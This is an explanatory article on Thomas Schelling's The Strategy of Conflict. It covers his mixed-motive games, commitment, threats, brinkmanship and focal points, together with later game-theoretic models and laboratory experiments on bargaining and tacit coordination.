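# Thomas Schelling's The Strategy of Conflict: mixed-motive games, tacit bargaining and focal points

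## The book, its mixed-motive games and the 2005 Nobel Prize

*The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the American economist Thomas Schelling (1921–2016), is a book of ten linked essays about situations in which each party's best move depends on what it expects the others to do. Schelling's central claim is that most conflicts are bargaining situations, because the adversaries share an interest, if only in avoiding a disaster that would hurt them both. He then analyses how a party can gain by giving up its own freedom to choose, and how people who cannot talk can settle on a "focal point", an outcome that each expects the others to expect because it stands out. The book became a classic in several social sciences and in the study of nuclear strategy, and Schelling shared the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2005.

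In 1960 Schelling was not yet forty and had recently become a professor at Harvard. His early articles were conventional economics. His five years in government, from 1948 to 1953, set him apart. He worked first with the Marshall Plan (the American aid programme for post-war Europe) and then at the White House. His Harvard colleague Richard Zeckhauser (1989), in *Reflections on Thomas Schelling*, records that Schelling then taught at Yale and spent the summer of 1957, and a full year from September 1958, at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force.

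In 1993, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling traced the book to his time as a graduate student. He had been reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the 1944 treatise by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, but not the treatise itself, when he had the idea that a bargainer can gain power by binding himself. The aid negotiations then gave him a steady supply of examples. "An Essay on Bargaining" appeared in a journal in 1956 and became chapter 2; a 1957 article on bargaining and limited war became chapter 3. For each concept he tried to find one large illustration and one "toy", such as cutting off a besieged army's supplies and turning off a nonpaying tenant's utilities to make him leave.

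Part I of the book contains these two articles and an opening chapter on why military strategy had so little theory. Schelling argued that the armed services, unlike medicine or public health, had no academic counterpart, so the literature on deterrence could not compare with the literature on smog. Part II proposes changes to game theory. Part III deals with threats and promises that involve chance, and Part IV with surprise attack, where mutual suspicion can push two sides into a war that neither wants. Three appendices follow, one on nuclear weapons in limited war and two on technical disputes with game theorists.

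### Game theory in the 1950s

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A payoff is what an outcome is worth to a player. In a game of strategy, unlike a game of skill or chance, no player can choose well without some expectation of what the others will choose.

The standard solution is the Nash equilibrium, introduced by the mathematician John Nash around 1950, which is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. The game theorist Roger Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives a simple case in which two people meet and each can be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly, each gets 50; if both are aggressive, each gets 20; if they differ, the aggressive one gets 40 and the friendly one nothing. A player who expects the other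 to be friendly does best to be friendly, getting 50 rather than 40, and one who expects aggression does best to be aggressive, getting 20 rather than nothing. Both matching pairs are therefore equilibria, although one is worse for both players. (There is a third, in which each is friendly with probability two-thirds.) If everyone believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, so the prediction would defeat itself. But when a game has several equilibria, players can't work out from the definition alone which one to expect.

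Nash's concept was still marginal when Schelling wrote. According to Myerson, most game theorists of the 1950s followed von Neumann in reducing a game to the total that each possible group of players could guarantee itself by cooperating. That simplification leaves out who moves first, who knows what, and who can make a credible promise, which are among a negotiator's main concerns.

The theory was strongest on zero-sum games, those of pure conflict, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A player can protect himself in these games with a "minimax" strategy, the one whose worst result is least bad, which may require choosing at random. Schelling saw that this makes threats and promises pointless. If my opponent's every gain is my loss, any message he sends to influence me can only hurt me, and I can avoid its influence by tossing a coin to decide my move. Theorists who had learned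 their methods on such games had little to offer on strikes, blackmail or deterrence. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), names Nash as an exception, since he had built two mathematical models of bargaining, but these left out the tactics that real bargainers use. Schelling did not think better mathematics was the remedy. He thought social scientists had been too willing to treat the whole subject as a branch of mathematics.

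### Between pure conflict and pure coordination

Schelling's remedy was to treat the zero-sum game as one limiting case and the coordination game as the opposite one. In a coordination game, the players rank the outcomes alike and need only match their choices. His example of a zero-sum game is chess, and his example of a coordination game is charades. In the leading textbook of the time, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had dismissed games of identical interest as trivial and treated the players as one person. Schelling objected that two people who want the same thing can still fail to get it if they cannot talk.

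The classification can be defined exactly on a graph that shows every possible outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. In a game of pure conflict, all the points lie on a downward-sloping line, so any outcome that is better for one player is worse for the other. In a coordination game, the line slopes upward. In a mixed-motive game, which Schelling also calls a bargaining game, the line joining at least one pair of points slopes down and the line joining at least one other pair slopes up.

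A footnote in the book tightens the definition of pure conflict. Suppose the possible outcomes are worth (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10) to the two players. They rank these in opposite orders, but both have reason to cooperate because they prefer the middle outcome to a coin toss between the extremes, which is worth an average of 5 to each. Strictly pure conflict therefore requires the points to lie on a *straight* downward line. It also requires that neither player can offer a bribe or threaten further damage, since either would add a point off the line. Few situations outside parlour games meet these conditions. Schelling thought that even war seldom does, unless it is a war of complete extermination. He based his claim that nearly all real conflicts are mixed on such reasoning and many examples, not on a count of cases.

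He illustrates the three types with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, the detective and the master criminal of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories. The two men are on separate trains, out of touch, and each must decide where to get off. In the first version Moriarty wins if they choose the same station and Holmes wins if they do not. With a prize of 1 and a loss of 1, and with Holmes's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

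| Zero-sum | Moriarty: first station | Moriarty: second station |
|---|---|---|
| **Holmes: first station** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Holmes: second station** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Whatever the outcome, one of them wishes he had chosen differently. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds, and each man's main concern is to keep his intentions secret.

In the second version both men win a prize if they get off at the same station, whichever it is:

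| Coordination | Moriarty: first station | Moriarty: second station |
|---|---|---|
| **Holmes: first station** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Holmes: second station** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, secrecy hurts both players. There are two good equilibria, and each player's only difficulty is guessing which one the other will guess.

The third version keeps the need to meet but gives each man a favourite station:

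| Mixed-motive | Moriarty: first station | Moriarty: second station |
|---|---|---|
| **Holmes: first station** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Holmes: second station** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both men still prefer either meeting to none, so the step from (0, 0) to either meeting slopes upward. They disagree about which meeting is better, so the step between the two slopes downward. There is again an equilibrium in random choices, in which each man picks his own favourite two times in three. They then miss each other five times in nine, and each averages only two-thirds, less than the 1 he would get by giving way.

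An announcement would also have a different effect in each of the three tables. If Holmes could let Moriarty know beyond doubt that he was bound to get off at the first station, he would lose in the zero-sum game, but in the coordination game he would solve the problem for both of them. In the mixed game he would get his 2, since Moriarty could do no better than follow him and take 1. One man can gain at the other's expense by publicly giving up his freedom of choice only in the mixed game.

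### Winning, deterrence and common interest

Because Schelling sees most conflicts as mixed, he defines "winning" as gaining by the standard of one's own values, rather than as beating the other side. A party can win by striking a bargain or by avoiding damage that would hurt both sides. Moriarty, who gets 1 in the third table, does worse than Holmes but far better than if he had stayed on the train out of spite. In Schelling's example of a strike, a successful one does not ruin the employer and may never take place.

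Schelling cares most about deterrence, which means persuading someone not to act by the prospect of how one would respond. He argues that deterrence, though usually thought of as something done to enemies, cannot work between parties whose interests are completely opposed. The tables help to show why. In a zero-sum game whatever hurts my opponent helps me, so I would inflict the punishment whether or not he did as I asked, and he would have no reason to comply. A deterrent threat needs some outcome that both sides want to avoid, and it carries an implied promise to hold back if the other side does too. The common interest need not come from shared values. Two people in the same boat have one, even if one of them got in only because he saw an advantage in tying their fates together. By the same logic, deterrence also applies between friends. Schelling's example is the American threat to withdraw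 to a "peripheral strategy" if France refused to ratify the treaty for a European Defence Community.

The idea that a single conflict can contain both opposed and common interests was new to at least one experienced reader, though it can seem obvious once stated. In his preface to the 1980 edition, Schelling recalls a visit to Harvard by John Strachey, a leading Marxist economist of the 1930s who had later held a defence post in Britain's Labour government and was writing a book on disarmament. Strachey told him how much *The Strategy of Conflict* had done for his thinking. Schelling tried to guess which of his subtler ideas had made the difference, but it was this basic one. Strachey had always known that conflict and common interest could exist side by side, but he had thought of them as separate things and had not grasped that both could be part of the structure of a single conflict. Schelling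 called this "an idea so rudimentary that I hadn't even known it wasn't obvious". One reader's account is weak evidence of what others understood, though Strachey had spent a career on class struggle, alliances and nuclear strategy, and was as likely as anyone to have come across the idea before.

### What "rational" means in the book

Schelling assumes that the players in his games are rational, meaning that they consciously calculate their advantages using an explicit and consistent set of values. He chose this assumption because it lets the theorist work out what a player would do by asking what he himself would do in that position. Schelling does not say that people are like this. The results are a "bench mark" for studying actual behaviour, and may turn out to be either a good approximation of it or a caricature.

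He also denies that people can be ranked on a single scale from rational to irrational. A person may have muddled values, miscalculate, or fail to receive a message, and a government may act erratically because it is a committee whose members want different things. Schelling remarks that Hitler, the French Parliament and the radar operators at Pearl Harbor may all have been irrational, but not in the same way. Some of these failings are useful, because someone who cannot hear a threat, or cannot be trusted to understand it, is hard to intimidate.

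This modesty makes the theory harder to refute, but it also limits what the theory can show. We can infer from a constructed game what consistent players would do, but we need separate evidence to know whether real negotiators and governments resemble them. The historian of economics Esther-Mirjam Sent (2006), in *Some Like it Cold*, lists the artificial "strategic man" among the standing criticisms of Schelling's work, together with his thin knowledge of history. The criticism of "strategic man" is strongest when a reader treats the bench mark as a forecast.

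### The prize shared with Robert Aumann

On 10 October 2005 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the economics prize jointly to Schelling and Robert Aumann, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, "for having enhanced our understanding of conflict and cooperation through game-theory analysis". The Academy's *Press release* (2005) highlights three findings from *The Strategy of Conflict*: that a party can strengthen its position by openly worsening its own options, that the ability to retaliate can be more useful than the ability to withstand an attack, and that a threat to retaliate is more credible and more efficient if the response is uncertain.

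In its longer scientific account, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also credited Schelling with recasting social life as a mixture of common and conflicting interests, studying coordination, and analysing how distrust alone can start a war. Game theorists in 1960 had no proper way to model players who are unsure of each other's preferences, and the Academy thought Schelling's formal treatment of distrust did "less than full justice to his intuition".

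The Academy also praised work outside The Strategy of Conflict. It credited a 1971 article in which Schelling showed that a mild wish not to be in a local minority can produce sharply segregated neighbourhoods, and a series of papers from the 1980s and early 1990s on self-command, such as the struggle to give up smoking. It mentioned two later books on arms and strategy, and suggested that Schelling's writings may well have contributed to deterrence and disarmament between the superpowers. It had little evidence for this, and conceded that military secrecy makes the influence hard to assess. It offered as a clue a 1993 award from the US National Academy of Sciences, though the award is better evidence of esteem than of influence.

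Aumann won his share of the prize for very different work, but both men studied how repeated dealings can sustain cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. If they play only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play for ever, however, a player who defects today gains 1 but may then lose 1 in every later round, once the other stops cooperating. In 1959 Aumann proved a general theorem about such repeated games. It implies that the players can sustain any feasible average payoffs in equilibrium, provided that each gets at least the lowest payoff to which the others could force them. Schelling had already written in 1956 that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy later opportunities for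 agreement, but he had not stated the idea exactly or proved it.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Conflict and cooperation through the lens of game theory* (2005), drew the same contrast between original concepts that needed very little mathematics and mathematical tools that made such concepts precise. Sent reports that the game theorist Martin Shubik thought Schelling had an inadequate grasp of the field's central theorems, while the economist Avinash Dixit answered that one can be "logically rigorous without being overtly mathematical".

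Schelling himself was unsure how much he had changed the field. In the 1980 preface he said his hope of turning game theory towards practical problems had been mistaken, because most game theorists had stayed "at the mathematical frontier". Myerson makes a good case that he was too gloomy, citing published acknowledgements of his work. In 1961 John Harsanyi, replying to Schelling's criticism, promised to extend his own theory to games in which players cannot be assumed to keep their agreements. A few years later Reinhard Selten took up the questions Schelling had raised about threats and promises. Harsanyi and Selten did more than anyone to make Nash's equilibrium the main tool of game theory, and in 1988 they wrote that Schelling had been the first to point out how much depends on whether players can make firm commitments.

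## The power to bind oneself: commitments, threats and promises

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, the seller would take anything above $15,000, and each knows the other's limit. Any price in between is better for both than no sale. But whatever price one of them insists on, the other knows that he would give way rather than lose the deal. The buyer should concede if he thinks the seller won't, and the seller won't if he thinks the buyer will, so each one's expectation depends on what he thinks the other expects. Schelling concluded that in such pure bargaining "there is no resting place". Because the two sides' preferences don't settle the price, he looked for an explanation in their tactics, above all in commitment, which means visibly and irreversibly giving up one's own freedom to choose.

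### The house sale

In Schelling's example, a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so is useless, because the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, so he would do better to walk away. The seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by making some of his own options worse, and the bet costs him nothing because he never has to pay it.

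The tactic can fail in several ways. The third party to the bet collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer him a small sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. Bets with many people would make such a deal harder. An angry seller may keep the house out of spite. If the seller never learns of the bet, it binds the buyer but doesn't influence the seller.

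The seller may also have bound himself, say to $19,000. Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding, so the first firm offer wins. But if the buyer and seller bargain by letter, each may sign an oath before the other's arrives, and they lose a sale that both wanted. A person known to be unreachable has an advantage, since nobody can deter him from swearing first.

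Outside such a culture, bargainers must rely on weaker devices. They can send an agent with fixed instructions, or stake their reputation in public. Union leaders who persuade their members to expect $2 an hour, when management plans to offer $1.60, make it hard for themselves to settle for less. A principle also helps. Nobody would believe that a demand for $2.07¼ was final, but a union can stand firm on a cost-of-living formula that produces that figure. The other side can respond by finding an ambiguity in the principle, which lets the union retreat without appearing to. Schelling admitted that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator has used such a tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident. His examples therefore show that these tactics are possible and make sense, but are weak evidence of how often people use them on purpose.

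### Threats and warnings

The buyer's commitment fixes what he will do, and works like moving first. A threat fixes how someone will respond to another's act, when he would prefer not to respond that way once the time came. Schelling distinguishes a threat from a warning, which tells the other party about a response one would want to make anyway. A householder who says he will call the police on a trespasser is giving a warning, but if he says he will shoot, he is making a threat. The trespasser only has to believe the warning, since it truthfully describes what the householder wants to do, but the threat needs a commitment because the householder would rather not shoot.

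Schelling drew his basic threat game as a graph without numbers. The following payoffs fit it, with North's first in each cell:

| Threat game | East accepts | East retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| **North stays** | 2, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **North moves** | 3, 2 | 1, 0 |

North wants to move and East wants him to stay. Once North has moved, East gets 2 by accepting and nothing by retaliating, so North can safely move and take 3. East can't prevent this by fixing his choice in advance. If he binds himself to accept, North moves. If he binds himself to retaliate whatever North does, North still moves, because he gets 1 by moving and 0 by staying, and East gets nothing. East needs a conditional commitment, to accept if North stays and retaliate if North moves. North then has to choose between 2 for staying and 1 for moving, so he stays, and East gets 3 without having to retaliate.

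If North's payoff from staying when East accepts is cut from 2 to 0, then under the same threat North would get 0 by staying and 1 by moving, so he would move anyway. East would only hurt himself by making the threat, so he accepts, and North gets 3. North does better than before because the outcome he would have settled for has become worse. This is one meaning of Schelling's remark that weakness in bargaining may be strength.

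North escapes East's threat if, before East makes it, he binds himself to move. Once East has bound himself, being stubborn or out of town no longer helps North.

Luce and Raiffa had held that a threat is plausible only when carrying it out would hurt the other party more than the person making it. Schelling disagreed. If retaliation left East with −10 instead of 0, North would still face a choice between payoffs of 2 and 1, and would still stay if he believed that East was bound. By the same reasoning, the driver of a new car can threaten to smash an old one with it. But the more the threatener would lose by retaliating, the more he must stake on his pledge. In the table, retaliating lowers East's payoff by 2, so his pledge holds only if he would lose more than 2 by breaking it. With −10 in the table, he would have to lose more than 12. Schelling worked through similar cases, in which the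 player with more to lose cannot find a large enough penalty to make his threat believable. Luce and Raiffa were wrong to rule out such threats in principle, but they had noticed a real difficulty in making them believable in practice.

### Promises and small steps

A promise is a commitment to the other party in a bargain, and people need one whenever an agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat. Schelling points out that the law gives corporations a "right" to be sued, without which nobody would lend them money. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but first needs the prisoner to bind himself not to inform. The prisoner might have to commit a crime in front of his captor, so that each could expose the other.

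A threat often fails unless a promise goes with it. In another of Schelling's examples, a robber with six bullets holds up twenty men. They could overpower him if they were willing to lose six men. They could disarm him without losing anyone by visibly binding themselves to rush him, but they would also have to promise not to kill him once he surrendered, or he would have no reason to give up. He could defeat the plan by binding himself to shoot whoever moves first, or by not understanding their language.

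When nobody can enforce a promise, the parties can sometimes split the bargain into small steps. Suppose two people would each give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does the same. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep his money, so neither wants to pay first. If they take turns paying $1,000, neither ever risks more than $1,000, and whoever stops early loses the other's remaining payments.

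Nobody loses anything by withholding the last payment, and if both foresee this, the payment before it is no safer, and so on back to the first. In his lecture notes on the book, Myerson gives an example of how such an arrangement can hold. Two people first play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both are friendly and 2 if both are aggressive, while a lone aggressor gets 5 and the other gets nothing. On its own, this game ends with both being aggressive. But suppose they will then play a second game with two equilibria, a friendly one worth 5 to each and an aggressive one worth 2. Each plans to be friendly until someone is aggressive, and aggressive from then on. Aggression in the first game now gains a player 2 but loses 3 in the second, so both stay friendly. This works because the final game gives them a good relationship that they could lose.

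According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, economists took more than forty years to fully formalize the argument for small steps. In 2002 Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas showed, in a model with two players, that people who take turns can often contribute substantially more to a shared good than people who have one chance each. But in such models contributions reach the fully efficient level only under strong assumptions, such as that players care as much about the distant future as about today. Small steps do help, as Schelling argued, but they usually secure less than an enforceable promise would.

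### The threat that leaves something to chance

Someone who makes a promise has to carry it out when it works, but someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only when it fails. The severity of a threat matters only because threats can fail, for example when the threatener has misjudged his adversary or the message does not get through. In chapter 7 Schelling shows how to reduce a threat that is too large by threatening a chance of disaster instead of certain disaster.

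Suppose a transgressor gains 1 if nothing happens and loses *X* in a disaster. If his act brings disaster with probability *p*, his expected result is (1 − *p*) − *pX*. This is negative, and so deters him, whenever *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *X*). If he would lose 9 in a disaster, any risk above 10 per cent deters him.

The threatener wants the smallest risk of disaster that will make the other side comply. Suppose he gains 1 if the other side complies, loses 9 in a disaster, and gets nothing if he makes no threat. One adversary in five will go ahead regardless. A threat of certain disaster is then worth 0.8 − 1.8, or −1, which is worse than making no threat. If a risk of about 10 per cent still makes the other four comply, the expected loss from adversaries who go ahead falls to about 0.18, and the threat is worth about 0.62.

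Chapter 8 explains why such a threat can also be easier to believe. If I say that I *may* retaliate, and the choice remains mine, my adversary will guess that I'd prefer not to when the time comes. Schelling's solution is to put part of the decision outside the threatener's control. If I threaten to tip over a boat with both of us in it, you won't believe me. If I rock it so that it might tip over, you have reason to worry, because I don't have to choose to drown us both. Between states, the danger may come from a false alarm, a panic or a misunderstanding in a crisis that neither government fully controls.

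Schelling called this tactic brinkmanship. He compared the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery further down, rather than a cliff edge where one can decide whether to jump. The threat keeps its force even if both sides survive, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

Shared risk is especially useful for making someone act, rather than stopping him. A driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun can speed up until the hitchhiker throws it out of the window. The driver must run a real risk while he waits, but one small enough to bear for a short time. A long wait is dangerous because a 1 per cent risk of disaster each week comes to about 41 per cent over a year.

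The argument only partly solves the credibility problem. In the example, a 10 per cent risk still gives the threatener an expected loss of 0.9, so his adversary may doubt that he will take even the first step. The exact figures also give a false sense of control, because nobody on Schelling's slope knows how likely he is to slip.

### Credibility made precise

Nash's equilibrium does not distinguish a credible threat from an empty one. In the threat game, suppose that North plans to stay and East plans to retaliate only if North moves. North would lose by moving, and East is already getting his best payoff, so neither gains by changing his plan. This is a Nash equilibrium even if East has not bound himself to retaliate, but only because North never moves and East never has to carry out his threat.

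In 1965 Selten introduced a stricter standard, subgame perfection. The players' plans must form an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points they never expect to reach. Once North has moved, East would do better to accept, so his plan to retaliate fails this standard. The only outcome left is that North moves and East accepts. But suppose East can first post a bond worth more than 2, which he loses if North moves and he does not retaliate. Retaliation then becomes his best response, and North stays. Selten's definition rules out a bare threat but allows one backed by a real commitment, which is the distinction Schelling had drawn in words.

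The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Schelling with inspiring Selten's idea and describes how economists then applied it. For example, a firm may build a costly factory with low running costs because this commits it to a large output, which makes its competitors less aggressive. Harsanyi's work of 1967–68 showed how to analyse games in which players do not know each other's payoffs. The Academy uses this method to rederive the argument for limited threats, which is that a country unsure whether its rival prefers war should often threaten retaliation with a probability below 100 per cent.

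### Deadlock in models and experiments

Schelling warned that both sides might bind themselves to incompatible demands, but did not work out how often they would. Suppose each bargainer can demand nearly everything, and each attempt at commitment succeeds half the time. A bargainer whose attempt fails can still accept the other's terms. Each therefore has little to lose by trying and may win nearly the whole prize, so both try. A quarter of the time, both succeed and there is no deal.

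In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford built a model in which each side, after making its demand, learns what it would cost to back down but not what it would cost the other. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) explains that deadlock can occur in this model. When high costs are unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock, because an aggressive demand is tempting if the other side will probably be able to back down. The result depends heavily on what the bargainers know. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reviews this work and reports that models typically predict an efficient deal when both sides know all the costs and can choose whether to back down. Commitment then changes how the gains are divided without destroying them.

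In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2023) called Schelling's treatment "impressionistic" and extended the analysis to many rounds. In each round both sides make a demand. If the demands clash, each side can stick to its own or concede, with a penalty that rises with the size of the concession. If both stick, they go on to another round. An extreme demand can backfire because it leaves the opponent so little room to concede that he is sure to hold firm. In equilibrium the two always reach a deal eventually. If they would renegotiate any plan that was bad for both, they agree at once. Otherwise, they may start with extreme demands and soften them gradually.

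Larger groups are more prone to conflict. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models talks in which any party can declare that it will reject any offer below a certain share. There is always an equilibrium with wasteful conflict if a deal requires everyone's consent, but there is none under majority rule.

Laboratory tests support Schelling's main claim, but people use their power less ruthlessly than the theory predicts. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of people divide €12. One proposed a split and the other set the smallest share he would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. Without commitments, proposers took the larger share. In a second version, the responder could first announce a binding minimum. A purely selfish responder should have claimed €10, but responders claimed about half or a little more. When both players could bind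 themselves at the same time, both chose about half. In the later rounds, pairs in both versions with commitments lost almost no money to disagreement, while pairs without commitments still lost a significant amount to rejected offers.

Chlaß and Miettinen attribute this restraint to reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity. An equal split is also an obvious focal point, which would help players who commit simultaneously avoid a clash. But the experimenters supplied commitments that were certain to hold and visible to both sides, whereas Schelling's house buyer has to make his own commitment binding and visible. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what people do with the power to commit than about how often real negotiators have it.

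A second experiment also found less harm from commitment than theory suggests. Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014), in *To Commit or not to Commit?*, tested a model in which neither side knows what it would cost the other to contribute to a shared good. In the model, one party's commitment therefore makes agreement less likely. This effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for players with motives other than money.

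### Schelling's complaint and Myerson's reply

Schelling complained in 1980 that most game theorists had kept to mathematics. Myerson replies that the book changed the mathematics. None of its examples used the group-based models that were standard in the 1950s. Schelling analysed many of his games by finding their Nash equilibria, and others depended on timing and information, which a simple table of payoffs tends to obscure. Myerson argues that Schelling showed theorists what they still needed. They went on to develop games of incomplete information (Harsanyi), equilibria for games with communication (Aumann, 1974) and "sequential" equilibria for games with moves made over time (David Kreps and Robert Wilson, 1982).

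Myerson can cite Harsanyi's and Selten's own acknowledgements. His case is weaker for the others, since he shows mainly that their work came later and met needs the book had exposed. He also answers only part of the complaint, because Schelling saw little sign of the theory in the journals that policy makers read. When Schelling put a few two-by-two tables into an article on arms control, the editor made him remove them to avoid intimidating readers.

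## Coordination without talking: Schelling's questions and later experiments

Commitments depend on communication, but Schelling also asked how people settle on an outcome when communication is incomplete or impossible, or when neither would trust what the other said. He called this tacit bargaining, in which people infer each other's proposals from actions and circumstances. He began with coordination games, in which everyone wants the same thing, because he thought the way people solve them would also explain how they bargain without talking.

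Schelling's opening example is a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. The husband can't just predict where his wife will go, because she will go wherever she expects him to go. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling thought they would probably find each other. He tried similar puzzles on what he called an "unscientific sample" of respondents, who had to give the same answer without communicating to win.

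| Puzzle | Most common answer |
|---|---|
| Heads or tails | Heads: 36 of 42 |
| One square in a four-by-four grid | Top left corner: 24 of 41 |
| A place to meet in New York City | Grand Central Station: a majority |
| A time of day to meet there | Noon: nearly everyone |
| Any positive number | 1: two-fifths |
| An amount of money, which the players win if they match | $1,000,000: 12 of 41 |
| A division of $100 into two piles | Equal piles: 36 of 41 |
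| The winner of a second ballot, after Robinson led Jones by 29 to 28 in the first | Robinson: 20 of 22 |

These answers match far more often than random ones would. Two people choosing squares at random would match one time in sixteen, but two of Schelling's respondents would both choose the top left square about one time in three, not counting matches on other squares.

### What makes a point focal

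Noon and the top left corner are examples of focal points. Schelling noticed that most successful answers were prominent, but they also had to be unique. The couple can't meet at the lost-and-found desk if the store has several. He also gave people maps and asked where two parachutists who had landed apart should meet. People went to the crossroads when a map had many houses and one crossroads, but most went to the house when it had one house and many crossroads. In one trial with a single house, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones.

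What stands out also depends on who the players are and what they know about each other. People lost on a circular plain might all walk to its centre, but only mathematicians would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. Schelling suspected that respondents chose Grand Central Station partly because they were in New Haven, Connecticut. He thought finding a focal point took imagination as much as logic, and that poets might be better at it than logicians.

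Someone asked for any number may name a lucky one, but someone who has to match a stranger does better to look for a number that stands out to both, such as 1, which comes first. That number need not be the average choice, or what most people would pick if left to themselves. Schelling had no comparison group to test this difference, but Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, asked one group simply to pick answers and another to try to match a partner. The second group matched much more often, so shared tastes alone can't explain the result.

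### When the players' interests conflict

Schelling then changed the puzzles so that the players still had to match but preferred different outcomes. In one, players A and B each choose heads or tails. A match on heads pays $3 to A and $2 to B, a match on tails pays the reverse, and a mismatch pays nothing. Schelling argued that B should accept the smaller prize if both expect heads, because B can't make a counter-offer without communication. Of 22 people in each role, 16 As and 15 Bs chose heads.

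Schelling was right that the players together did substantially better than chance, but A took all of the gain. In the plain version of the puzzle, random pairs would match about 75 per cent of the time. Here they would match on heads 16/22 × 15/22 of the time and on tails 6/22 × 7/22, or about 58 per cent in all. A would average about $1.66 and B about $1.25, which is exactly what B would average if both tossed coins. Heads was still the better choice for B, worth about $1.45 against these As compared with 82 cents for tails, so the Bs who chose tails in the hope of $3 lowered the B average.

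The disadvantaged player gains more from following the clue when there are more ways for the players to fail to agree. In another puzzle, three players called A, B and C each wrote down the three letters in any order. If all three lists agreed, the player whose letter came first got $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Nine of 12 As, 10 of 12 Bs and 14 of 16 Cs wrote ABC. Random trios of these players would agree on ABC about 55 per cent of the time, while lists in random order would agree about 3 per cent of the time. C would average about 55 cents, compared with 6 cents if all three players wrote the letters in random order.

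The clues in the other puzzles were more varied:

- **The river.** Two commanders each drew a line on a map for their troops to hold, and would clash if the lines overlapped or left a gap. Fourteen on each side, a clear majority, followed the river. The 15 who did not drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings among them would have avoided a clash.
- **The tax.** Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to write down shares of a $25 tax without consulting each other. Seven of ten with the lower income and five of six with the higher chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details such as family size and spending habits, most people went back to an equal split.
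- **The mediator.** A man who had lost $16 and the man who found it had to submit compatible claims or lose the money. A mediator suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, and all 15 respondents accepted.

Schelling did not think these outcomes were especially fair. The tax puzzle has the same structure as dividing $25 between two people, so the income figures matter only because they suggest an answer. In principle, a graduated tax would be as reasonable as a proportional one, but no particular graduation is obvious enough for both players to choose it without talking. A player who dislikes the obvious answer has to consider what other answer both could choose.

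The questionnaires were small, informal and unpaid, so respondents gave up no real money by accepting $2. The results show that people can coordinate on such clues, since 36 heads out of 42 is too many to be luck, but not how often they would do so for money. Even the fall in the share choosing heads, from 86 per cent in the plain version to 70 per cent when interests conflicted, could be chance in samples of this size.

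### Tests with real money

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, ran a controlled version of the conflict puzzle. Two players each chose between options labelled X and Y, and earned money only if they matched. In some games both options paid each player $5. In others, one option paid slightly more to the first player and the other slightly more to the second. The results appear in a review by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*:

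| Payoffs if the players match | Players choosing X | Expected rate of matching |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 and $5 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 and $5 | 48% | 47% |

A difference of ten cents was enough to eliminate the label's influence, and the players then coordinated less often than if they had tossed coins. This is a serious problem for Schelling's extension of focal points to bargaining, because he expected a sensible player to accept a much larger disadvantage.

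Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, ran similar games with payoffs from a tenth to three times as large. Higher stakes made people more likely to choose the prominent label when payoffs were equal, but made no difference when payoffs were unequal.

Other cues have helped players coordinate despite much larger conflicts of interest. The 2020 review describes a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which one equilibrium gave the first player 600 points and the second player 200, and the other reversed the amounts. Pairs reached the first player's preferred equilibrium 19 per cent of the time when both chose at once, and 62 per cent of the time when the first player moved first. The second player could not see the first player's move, but the order of play still singled out one of the two players.

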